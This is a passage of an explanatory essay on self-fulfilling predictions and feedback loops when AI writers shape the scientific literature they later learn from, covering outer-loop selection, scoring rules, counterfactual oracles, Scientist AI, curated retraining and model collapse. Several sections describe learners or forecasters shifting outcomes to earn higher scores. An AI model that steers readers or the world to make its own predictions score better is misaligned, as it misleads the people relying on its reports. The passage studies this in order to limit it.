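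Because an outer loop judges a learner after several rounds, it can reward behaviour that raises later scores. But learners also failed when the interval was a single round, which this does not explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to score well. In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. When one defects, it earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round the original defector earns −0.5, because its own last choice was to defect, while the copy earns 0.5 and replaces it. Defectors keep overwriting each other, so defection does not take over.

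A control experiment supports this account. The researchers removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action from past rounds. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner came to cooperate most of the time, although it was still meant to maximise only the current reward. This required a specially chosen starting state, and from other starts the learner always defected. Still, it means that a short-sighted learner can act as if it were pursuing future rewards even without selection among versions.

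Their remedy, context swapping, moves learners between parallel copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now to improve the next round, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were only ten of them and selection took place every round.

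Context swapping worked less well in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw returned more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender learn faster and predict clicks more accurately, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused this extra change only if they were right more than 60% of the time. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the extra change. The researchers believe that the method is unsuitable here because the copies become too different from one another, so a recommender that suits one audience may not suit the next.

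Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how easily real audiences change. It does show that a developer can alter a learner's behaviour by changing the method of selecting learners, without changing the measure of success.

### Why better scoring is not enough

Another possible solution is to choose a scoring rule that doesn't reward false predictions. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if forecasters get their highest expected score only by reporting what they believe. Squared error has this property, and so does the loss that developers use to train language models. But the guarantee assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces back to at least 1956. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary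 Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that, for yes-or-no questions, strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation when this assumption does not hold. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in his model, which includes audits of the forecaster.

Oesterheld and colleagues count a prediction as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen after publishing it. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest prediction in which a different prediction scores better. This is true even if the world responds to predictions so weakly that retraining would settle on a stable prediction.

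Such situations are also typical. If the response were drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no prediction other than 0 or 1 would be both honest and optimal. The bank formula shows why. At an honest prediction, the first part of the slope is zero. For that prediction to be optimal, the second part must also be zero, which happens only if p is exactly 0.5 or the response is flat at that point.

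Weak influence allows only small errors. With the squared error, the gap between the optimal report and the truth is at most the steepest slope of the response times the report's distance from even odds (equal probabilities, if there are more than two outcomes). The error can therefore be largest when the report is close to certainty. The researchers simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 1,000 random responses, and 948 of the simulations finished in time. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. Because the responses were random, this is not an estimate of any real forecaster's influence.

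For questions with two outcomes, special scoring rules can bring the optimal report arbitrarily close to honesty if the strength of the influence has a known limit. But these rules must penalise a small error near one probability exponentially more than the same error near another, so a model trained on them might learn to predict well only in part of the range. If several honest predictions exist, the rule still favours the highest or the lowest. For three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Most questions about a literature have at least three outcomes. For example, the evidence on QRN1 could come out in favour, against or mixed.

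They recommend changing the training procedure instead, so that it holds the outcome fixed while improving the prediction, as the ordinary gradient does. A developer who wants honest predictions therefore has more reason to worry about reinforcement learning and how versions are selected than about the scoring formula.

### Designs that limit influence

#### Scoring only the unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle". Occasionally and at random, an "erasure" event hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the real outcome and scores the hidden answer against it. If there is no erasure, people read the answer but the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens. The reward is

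R = I·S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. Only unread answers can earn anything, so influence over readers brings no reward. The best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads it.

They tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company on course for a profit of 6 would therefore make 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The self-confirming forecast would have been 10.5. As training went on, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. The design causes this error, because even the forecasts people read predict what would happen if nobody read them.

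That loss of accuracy may be acceptable in a reference article. Take the response 0.2 + 0.5p for QRN1 and suppose that an unread article has the same effect as one stating 0. A counterfactual oracle would state 0.2, and publication would raise support to 0.3. The article's forecast would be ten percentage points too low, but readers would learn how much support the hypothesis would have without the article.

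The practical drawbacks are greater. If FutureHouse had trained WikiCrow this way and withheld 1% of its articles, about 190 genes would have had no article, and FutureHouse would have had to wait years for other groups to study them. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world that contains the second oracle's answer. A rival AI encyclopedia that covered the withheld genes would cause the same problem.

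*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the world model that the system uses for planning, so no real reader loses an answer. The design depends on that model correctly predicting what would happen without an answer. The paper also points out that people often want the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy. When they ask an oracle about future risks, they hope its warnings will prove false because someone acted on them.

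Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. It suits a question such as which of 20 stocks will rise most, but an oracle cannot write an encyclopedia article by choosing from such a list.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, treats a language model as a predictor of the text that would appear under given conditions, so that users direct it by choosing the conditions. This suggests that, instead of using erasure, users could ask for the article that would exist in a world where nobody reads the model's output. Nobody would have to withhold anything, but without hidden answers to check, the developer cannot easily tell whether the model has predicted that world or just written its usual article.

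#### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as an alternative to AI agents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as an architectural bet that developers can direct growing capability into theories and calibrated predictions instead of open-ended action. A follow-up to the proposal by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), explains how Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, would have to be trained and addresses two ways a predictor might acquire goals.

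People write with aims in mind, and a model that learns to continue their text may reproduce those aims by imitation. The proposed remedy is to label most text as a record that someone made a claim. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe, which would count as evidence that the company said so and not as proof of safety. The Predictor estimates separately whether the claim is true.

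If the QRN1 sentence, which claims that researchers regard the gene as promising, returns in a journal paper, the system would record that the paper makes this claim and would still have to explain why. One possible explanation is that the paper copied an AI-written article. But if the paper shows no trace of its source, the Predictor might well treat the claim as an independent opinion. Bengio and colleagues specify only what this labelling must achieve and do not yet offer a finished algorithm.

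The other possible source of goals is feedback from the world. Training must therefore be "consequence-invariant", which means that nothing in it may reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The rule also applies when developers choose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They may compare checkpoints only on the fixed dataset, which rules out the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues tested. Developers therefore cannot choose the better model by seeing which one's predictions turned out best, though that would be an obvious way to do it.

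Under this design, the Predictor can still estimate what would follow if the system published a given answer, much as it would for any other action. If several answers would make themselves true, separate code selects one by explicit criteria that auditors can inspect. In the bank example, the developers would have to decide openly whether to prefer a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9, whereas in ordinary training the choice would depend on the starting point. If no answer would make itself true, the code can choose the one that differs least from its predicted result.

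Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue, without measuring either number, that both are small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training gives no signal that leads towards them. This argument fits the AI writer's loop poorly, because one overconfident sentence that researchers copy could cause harm without any coordinated errors. The theorem also leaves out harm from honest mistakes.

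Consequence-invariance also applies to one training run at a time. Observations made after deployment may enter the dataset for the next run, labelled like any others. The next model would then learn from a literature that the previous one had influenced. No run would reward steering, but the series of runs could settle on a self-fulfilling prediction, as in the earlier retraining examples.

### What carries over to an AI writer

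The results on scoring rules do not apply directly to a system like WikiCrow, because its published design does not score an article by what the field does afterwards. Without such a score, the writer is not rewarded for favouring the outcome that is easiest to predict. Armstrong's concern about accuracy is also weaker here. An article that summarises existing studies can be accurate when it appears, whatever its later effect, so the writer doesn't need to search for a self-consistent answer.

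Retraining can still lead to self-fulfilling text, as in the first QRN1 example, and the text does not have to contain numbers. Suppose researchers are more likely to regard a gene as promising if the AI writer has called it promising, and each new version of the writer uses the word as often as the latest literature does. More genes will then be regarded as promising than if the writer had never used the word, although no version gained anything by promoting them.

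The concern about imitation applies more directly, since AI writers run on language models that learned from human text. Researchers have reasons to present their subject as important, and a model trained on thousands of their introductions may call QRN1 promising because researchers usually describe the genes they study in similar terms. Bengio and colleagues add that developers often train models further on human ratings, which rewards an answer for its effect on the rater. Neither process aims at a particular state of kidney research, but both could give the articles a consistent slant, which can change the direction of a field even if the writer has no preference about where it goes.

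Edison's plan to train Kosmos on a drug company's data is closer to the setting of the theorems. If training only fits the recorded results of experiments, the gradient does not account for how Kosmos's reports influenced which experiments took place. If training instead rewards reports that were followed by good results, that influence affects the reward, and the client may want it to. A less welcome possibility is that a system rewarded for correct predictions could recommend experiments whose results are easy to predict.

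For an encyclopedia, an incentive would most likely come from how developers compare versions of the AI writer. Suppose a developer publishes articles by two versions, waits three years, and keeps the version whose claims have more support in current papers. If researchers copied one version's sentences more often, that version will do better in the comparison, even if it was no more accurate at the start. Its successor will inherit whatever made the sentences easy to copy. Krueger and colleagues found such effects mainly with large populations and frequent selection. A developer may compare only a few versions a year, so chance would probably affect the outcome more than copying would.

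The problem is also easier to fix than it is in a recommender. The developer can test every version against papers that appeared before any version had published, or have each version write about genes that the other versions covered earlier. Neither precaution affects which texts readers choose to repeat and cite, and readers make those choices far more often than developers do.

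## Selection among texts over many generations

Readers, editors and search services determine which texts stay in circulation, and so which texts the next version of an AI writer learns from. Even a slight preference for one kind of text can build up over many rounds and change a literature greatly, without anyone, including the AI writer, intending it. Krueger and colleagues simulated selection among learners rather than among texts.

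Suppose an AI writer words half of its articles about genes cautiously ("may slow scarring") and half boldly ("slows scarring"), and readers are 1.2 times as likely to keep a bold article as a cautious one. Readers keep an article when they do anything that leaves it in the training data for the next version, such as citing it, ranking it high or publishing it. The developer trains the next version on the kept articles, and that version writes bold and cautious articles in the same proportions as its training data.

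Each round then multiplies the odds of a bold article by 1.2. The odds start at 1 to 1 and reach 6.2 to 1 after ten rounds and 38 to 1 after 20, so the bold share rises from 50% to 86% and then to 97%. The preference behind this would be hard to notice, because a reader choosing between one bold and one cautious article would pick the bold one about 55% of the time.

A weaker preference has the same result but takes longer. With a factor of 1.02, the bold share reaches 86% after 92 rounds. The total time also depends on the length of each round. Ten rounds take years if each requires a new language model, but a writer that revises its articles from search results could complete ten much sooner.

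### Why the reward enters as an exponential

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues worked out the general case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). Their motivating example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users ask for a larger version of the one they like, and the dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users chose this way. Training a model on JourneyDB therefore also trains it on users' preferences.

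Each round of their model has three steps:

1. The current model produces K candidates independently. It produces a given text x with probability pₜ(x), where t counts the rounds.
2. A user picks one candidate. Every text has a reward r(x), which measures how much users like it, and the chance of picking a candidate is its eʳ divided by the sum of eʳ over all K.
3. The developer trains the next model to make the picked texts as probable as possible.

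With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, the third step produces a model whose outputs have exactly the distribution of the picks. The only remaining question is how often the pick is x. Since x could be any of the K candidates, and each position is equally likely,

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · E[ K·e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(xₖ₋₁)) ]

where E is the average over the K − 1 rival candidates, x₁ to xₖ₋₁. Now divide the top and bottom of the fraction by K. As K grows, the term for x itself in the denominator becomes negligible, and the rest approaches the average of eʳ over everything the model writes. In the limit,

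pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r(x) / (average of eʳ)

The denominator is the same for every text, so after t rounds the probability of x is proportional to p₀(x)·e^(t·r(x)). In the wording example, eʳ is 1.2 for bold articles and 1 for cautious ones, so their rewards are about 0.18 and 0.

Selection is weaker with fewer candidates, because when readers choose among K texts, no text can become more than K times as probable in one round. If readers always chose between two articles, the bold share would be 71% after ten rounds and would take 20 rounds to reach 86%.

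The derivation also assumes that users' preferences never change and that each model learns only from the latest picks. A scientific literature, however, keeps its old papers. If the developer instead trained every version on all the articles so far, with equal numbers from each round, the bold share of the whole collection would be only 59% after ten rounds and 62% after 20. But a search service that ranks old papers by citations also selects among them, so keeping old papers would limit the growth of the bold share less than these figures suggest.

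### What happens to the average and the variance

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of eʳ rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K · (variance of eʳ) / e^r*

where r* is the highest reward the starting model can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The proof requires such a ceiling. The more the texts differ in reward, the faster the average rises, and as it approaches its maximum the variance goes to zero.

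In the wording example, the average starts at 1.1 and the variance at 0.01. With many candidates, the first round raises the average by 0.0091, slightly more than the guaranteed 0.0083. After 20 rounds, the average is 1.195, close to the maximum of 1.2, and the variance has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, which leaves little variation for selection to act on.

Texts that share the highest reward stay in the same proportions relative to one another. If bold articles all earn the highest reward and half of them are about kidney genes at the start, half still are at the end. Selection therefore removes variety only where texts differ in reward, whereas recursive training can cause a more general loss of variety even without any preference.

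A reward can, however, favour some texts over others in ways that nobody chose. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500, using an image classifier to simulate users' choices. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate, as expected. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the class proportions still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others.

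Bold wording could spread in the same way. If editors preferred short abstracts and bold abstracts tended to be shorter, bold wording would become more common even if no editor liked it. The experiment supports the mechanism but can't show how quickly it would act in a literature, where the preferences are unknown and real people make many of the choices.

### How much fresh text limits the drift

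Fresh text that the AI writer has not influenced pulls the mixture back towards its original proportions. Let b be the current bold share and suppose that a tenth of each round's training text is fresh and evenly split. The next bold share is then

0.05 + 0.9 · 1.2b / (1 + 0.2b)

which settles at about 77%. If half of the text is fresh, it settles at about 54%. Fresh text therefore limits the drift without cancelling it, and the original 50:50 is no longer a stable point unless all the text is fresh.

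This assumes that human authors never pick up the AI writer's style. The last column of the table shows the results if they partly do, with the bold share of fresh text halfway between 50% and the share in the latest training data.

| Fresh text in each round | Long-run bold share, fresh text evenly split | Long-run bold share, fresh text follows halfway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |
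| 10% | 77% | 86% |
| 50% | 54% | 59% |

Ferbach and colleagues proved two results about such mixtures, for a loop that starts from the distribution of the fresh data. First, the average of eʳ stays above its starting value, so selection continues to have some effect. Second, the model can't move arbitrarily far from the fresh data if the selected share of the training data is below 1/K. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, that threshold is a quarter. If selected outputs make up a fifth of the training data, no output can become more than four times as probable as it is in the fresh data.

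With many candidates the guarantee no longer holds, because the theorem covers users with extremely strong preferences. The wording example still settles because the preference in it is weak. In the image experiment, training on a mixture of two-thirds real pictures kept the classes roughly equal, although the average reward rose for a while before levelling off.

### Readers who disagree, and readers who adapt

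Readers in a scientific field have different tastes. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied selection by two groups with different preferences. They proved that if each group's choices do little to promote what the other group likes, a model can keep producing both groups' favourites indefinitely without fresh data, in proportions close to each group's share of the choices.

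That condition requires strong preferences. Suppose that 60% of choices come from readers who are ten times as likely to keep a bold article as a cautious one, and 40% from readers with an equally strong preference for cautious articles. The share of bold articles then settles at 62%. But if both preferences are only 1.2 to 1, cautious articles die out, because the readers who prefer them still often choose bold ones. At that strength, both kinds survive only if the larger group makes less than about 55% of the choices. Disagreement among readers therefore gives little protection against preferences too slight to notice.

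Reading can also change what readers like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which users' preferences move after every round towards the typical features of the latest outputs. If training uses only selected outputs, any output with distinct features can end up as the only one left, provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the generative model and users' preferences. The researchers call this "winner lock-in". Bold wording could then win because readers had grown used to it, even if cautious wording would also have won with the same early lead.

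Enough fresh data leads to the same outcome from every starting point, but the amount needed may be large. Wei and colleagues' general bound allows one round of selection to enlarge the difference between two models more than sixfold, so the bound alone guarantees a single outcome only if less than a sixth of the training data comes from the model. Loops may well settle with a larger share of model-written data, as the wording example does.

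Preferences can also combine across stages. *The Alignment Game* (2025) describes a loop in which a model's owner first selects the outputs for training, and the public then selects among the new model's outputs. When there are many candidates, the factors by which each stage favours an output multiply. An AI writer's article may have to pass an editor, a search ranking and an author looking for something to cite. If two of these each favour bold wording by a factor of 1.1, together they favour it by a factor of 1.21.

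Some selectors may have their own agenda. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated users who choose outputs to misdirect the next model, and found that adding a limited amount of real data failed to defend against them. A group that systematically cited articles favouring its own hypothesis could similarly misdirect an AI writer, if it produced enough citations to affect what the writer reads.

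### Change without selection

A literature can also change when nobody prefers any of its texts. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) define drift in language as unbiased sampling error in how people acquire, process or produce it. Suppose that half the articles in a literature use bold wording and half use cautious wording, that readers have no preference between them, and that the next version of the AI writer learns from 100 articles picked at random. The bold share will typically rise or fall by about five percentage points in the first round, with either direction equally likely. Without fresh text, one wording eventually disappears, and each is equally likely to survive.

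With 10,000 articles, drift typically changes a phrase's share by only half a percentage point in the first generation, so it is a poor explanation for a steady shift in common phrases across a large literature. Drift matters more for a claim about an obscure gene that appears in only three or four papers, because losing one of them can change the apparent balance of evidence.

Learners' expectations can give the change a direction. In iterated learning, each learner studies data that the previous learner produced and then produces data for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of learners who use Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data. It updates these probabilities using the data it receives, picks a hypothesis at random according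 to the updated probabilities, and produces new data from that hypothesis. Over many generations, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

Suppose that each writer in a chain reads one abstract by its predecessor and infers whether the field's style is bold or cautious. A writer who thinks the style is bold writes a bold abstract 80% of the time, and one who thinks it is cautious writes a cautious abstract 80% of the time. All the writers have a prior of 70% for bold. Even if the first writer believes the style is cautious, the next one has a 48% chance of believing it is bold, and after five generations the chance is almost exactly 70%, although no reader has selected anything. If each writer reads five abstracts instead of one, the chance rises more slowly, reaching 48% after five generations,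 but it still settles at 70%.

The proof starts with a learner whose hypothesis already follows the prior. The data this learner produces have the distribution that a Bayesian learner with the same prior expects before seeing anything. Averaged over such data, the posterior equals the prior, so the next learner's hypothesis also follows the prior. The chain is guaranteed to converge to the prior only if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not alternate between them in a fixed cycle.

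The result depends on learners sampling their hypotheses from the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish found that learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis are harder to predict, because the amount of data also matters. In the one-abstract example, such a writer with a 70% prior for bold adopts the style of the abstract it read, so its preference for bold has no effect and the long-run figure is 50%. With an 85% prior, it concludes that the style is bold whatever it reads, and the long-run figure is 100%.

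An AI writer that searches the literature also differs from the model in that it reads more than the output of a single predecessor. WikiCrow read passages from many papers by different people, and some of those papers contained new experiments. When evidence keeps arriving from outside the chain, the prior alone does not determine the outcome. The theorem more closely describes a language model trained repeatedly on its own text.

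### Iterated learning with language models

Several recent studies treat language models as the learners in such chains. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the theorem to measure a model's prior. If a chain of answers converges to the prior, running one long enough reveals the assumptions the model started with. The paper includes the caveat that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether models choose randomly or deterministically, which matters because a chain of deterministic choices need not end at the prior.

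Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied the theory to models that learn from text produced by other models. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, summarize the result as a proof that if a model's learning from its prompt approximates Bayesian inference, repeated self-training strengthens its prior biases in every round. *On the Amplification of Linguistic Bias through Unintentional Self-reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already pointed to slants in word choice, tone and flow that are not overtly harmful but can influence how people use language.

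Guo and colleagues tested learning and selection separately. They used two language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and had each generation write 50,000 passages. They trained the next generation from the same original model, so only the text carried changes forward. They kept every passage in one condition, a random 70% in another, and in a third the 70% that scored highest on tests of whether a reader could recover the content. A larger language model did the scoring.

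One of the researchers' measures was how closely similarity in meaning goes with similarity in sentence structure. When they kept everything, it rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. To check whether the early rise came only from tidying up messy text, they repeated the test with artificial starting text that was already highly regular. The measure still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. Selecting for recoverable content prevented the decline, but random removal didn't.

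The rise and fall without any filter fit a learning bias better than drift, because random error would not follow the same path in repeated runs. The contrast between the two filters shows that selection can preserve something useful, depending on what it selects for. The work is a preprint with five runs per condition. It measures sentence structure, so it doesn't show whether selection would keep scientific claims accurate.

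### What "implicit optimisation" means

Ferbach and colleagues describe selection with retraining as implicit preference optimisation. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which raises a model's score on a measure of human preferences (the reward) while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. With many candidates, t rounds of selection and retraining produce the same distribution of outputs as this training with a penalty of strength 1/t. Under the same idealised assumptions, twenty rounds of citing and retraining would therefore have the same effect as one deliberate training run with a penalty of 0.05. This can happen without developers knowing the reward or readers knowing that they supply it.

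The equivalence concerns the outputs, and the loop lacks several things people usually associate with a goal, including planning. Suppose a cautious article on QRN1 would prompt better experiments, and three years later readers would keep the resulting articles twice as readily. In the model, this later benefit doesn't count in the cautious article's favour, because each round depends only on what readers keep in that round. Someone trying to maximise readers' approval over ten years would take it into account.

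The loop also doesn't search for new ways to raise the reward, as a person promoting QRN1 might by writing to editors or organising a conference. Each round multiplies existing probabilities, so a text with zero probability under the first model still has zero probability after a thousand rounds. Real language models do generalise, and a model trained on bold articles may invent bold phrases that none of them contained, but it doesn't invent them in order to win more readers.

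The loop doesn't resist correction either. If readers of the 86% bold literature came to prefer cautious wording by the same factor, ten more rounds would bring it back to 50:50. A system that wanted bold wording might try to change the readers' minds or hide the boldness. Waiting too long can still make the change hard to undo. After 50 rounds favoring bold wording, only about one article in 9,100 would be cautious, and in a collection of 10,000, chance could easily remove the last one. Readers who came to prefer caution would then have no cautious articles to choose until someone wrote one.

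An observer can predict the loop's direction from the selectors' behaviour. An editor could send reviewers bold and cautious versions of the same abstract and compare the acceptance rates, and a search company could compare how high it ranks them. Either comparison would estimate part of the factor in a single round, long before the shift became visible in the literature. PaperQA2 also uses citation counts, so the AI writer's own search is another selector to test.

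## Experiments on training models on model-written text

A model trained on its own output can lose accuracy and variety even if nobody favors some texts over others. Researchers call this model collapse, but they disagree about how severe the loss must be for the term to apply. The evidence comes from small models that researchers retrained a few times and from equations simple enough to solve exactly, so whether a result applies to a scientific literature depends on whether its assumptions hold there.

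### A curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest case is a bell curve, or Gaussian, which has only two adjustable numbers, its mean and its variance (a measure of spread). Each generation draws 100 random numbers from the current curve, fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and discards the old one. Maximum likelihood picks the curve that makes the 100 numbers most probable, so the new variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean.

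The average squared distance of a sample's numbers from their own mean tends to be slightly smaller than the true variance, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. With n numbers, its expected value is (n − 1)/n of the true variance, which is 99% when n is 100. With 100 numbers per generation, the expected variance therefore falls by 1% each generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

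Most runs end with a variance below the average, because a few runs with unusually large variances pull the average up. The variance grows in some generations and shrinks in others by chance, and its median after 100 generations is about 13% of the original. The curve's mean also drifts, typically by 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance), because no new data correct it.

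Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the variance estimate but doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero, with probability 1, as the number of generations grows. The expected variance stays at its original value only because very rare runs reach enormous variances.

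"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) defines collapse as a process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set, so that later models misperceive reality. In "early" collapse the model loses rare cases, and in "late" collapse its output barely resembles the original data. Rare cases can be lost through sampling alone. A claim that appears in 1% of texts has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100, and a model that learns only from that sample can't restore it.

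### The 2024 experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues also ran an experiment that made the problem widely known when *Nature* published it in July 2024. They used OPT-125m, a Meta language model that was small for its time, with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and measured its perplexity on other articles from the same source. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34.

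To make data for the next generation of the model, the researchers cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the current model continue each block by another 64. They tuned the next model on these continuations, which made a dataset the same size as the original. They ran each experiment five times, and their sample outputs extend to the ninth generation.

In one condition, later generations trained on no original text. The researchers describe the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, not from 20 to 28, because tuning on real text already gave a perplexity of 34. The output also went off topic. Given a passage about who built medieval church towers, the first model continued with revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different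 colours.

In the other condition, each generation's training set also included a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. The comparison is only suggestive, because these models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five.

Generating the text with beam search may have worsened the loss of variety. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it leaves out unusual phrases even before any retraining. The Gaussian example, by contrast, draws at random. Repetition was also common in the output, but penalising it made matters worse and roughly doubled the perplexity.

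### Adding synthetic text instead of replacing the old

The Gaussian example and the first condition of the *Nature* experiment both discard old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that data on the internet accumulate instead. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and each generation of models then wrote a new set as large as the original.

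When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models' error on test stories rose from one generation to the next, and by the eighth generation a model with 125 million parameters was writing words such as "possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones instead, the error stayed level or fell. Under replacement, the error rose faster when sampling was less random, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

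One control experiment gave later generations as much text as accumulation would have, but all of it newly generated. The error still rose, though more slowly, so the extra quantity of text explains only part of accumulation's advantage. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the study tests replacement against accumulation, not what models lose without human writing. Accumulation was less successful for image models trained on faces. Their error kept rising slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

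### Why the error stays bounded

The invented gene QRN1 can illustrate why accumulation helps. Suppose losing the gene reduces scarring by a fixed percentage, and one batch of experiments measures this reduction with a typical error of 5 percentage points. A model learns the result. Every later batch is synthetic and is the model's current estimate plus a new random error of the same typical size.

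If each batch replaces the last, each generation adds its full error to the total. The squares of independent errors add on average, so after 100 generations the squared error is 100 times the original and the typical error is ten times as large, rising from 5 points to 50.

If the batches accumulate and the model averages all of them, the batch in generation t makes up only 1/t of the data. Its fresh error enters the estimate at 1/t of its size, and so adds only 1/t² to the squared error. The total is the original squared error times

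1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. The typical error therefore never exceeds 6.4 points.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same result for linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of input variables. With d inputs, T data points per batch and a noise variance of σ², the expected squared error after n generations is

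σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²)

The bracket becomes n under replacement. If each generation instead trains on a growing dataset written entirely by the latest model, the bracket becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit but very slowly.

A bounded error is a modest achievement, however. A model that ignored every synthetic batch would stay at 5 points, so accumulation limits the damage without adding any knowledge. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, extended the calculation to batches that are partly real, which are closer to what a literature receives. Applied to the QRN1 example, the formulas of the two groups give these results:

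| Training data in generation 100 | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Latest batch only, all synthetic | 50 |
| One batch 100 times as large, all synthetic | 11.4 |
| All batches, of which only the first is real | 6.4 |
| All batches, later ones 90% synthetic | 4.4 |
| All batches, later ones 50% synthetic | 1.2 |
| All batches, all real | 0.5 |

When less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/t, as it would with real data alone, though from a higher level. When more than half is synthetic, it falls more slowly. At 90%, a hundred generations of research reduce the estimate's error only from 5 points to 4.4.

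Amin and colleagues proved that when the synthetic share is high enough, giving the first, uncontaminated batch more weight works better than averaging all the data equally. For tasks that sort cases into two classes, they found that a model fit to all the data so far can stop improving once more than half of the new labels are synthetic. They also constructed methods that reach the right answer at any level of contamination, but without considering how much computation those methods would need.

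### When synthetic text is wrong in the same direction

The synthetic batches above scatter evenly around the current estimate, so they get better as the estimate does. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied synthetic data that follow a wrong rule and never improve. Let p₂ be the synthetic share of the training data and c² the average squared difference between the wrong rule's answers and the right ones. For linear regression with n data points in total and few inputs relative to n, the expected squared error is approximately

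σ²d/n + p₂²c²

More data reduces the first term but not the second. With unlimited data, the model converges to a weighted average of the right rule and the wrong one, so its answers are off by p₂ times the difference between the two rules.

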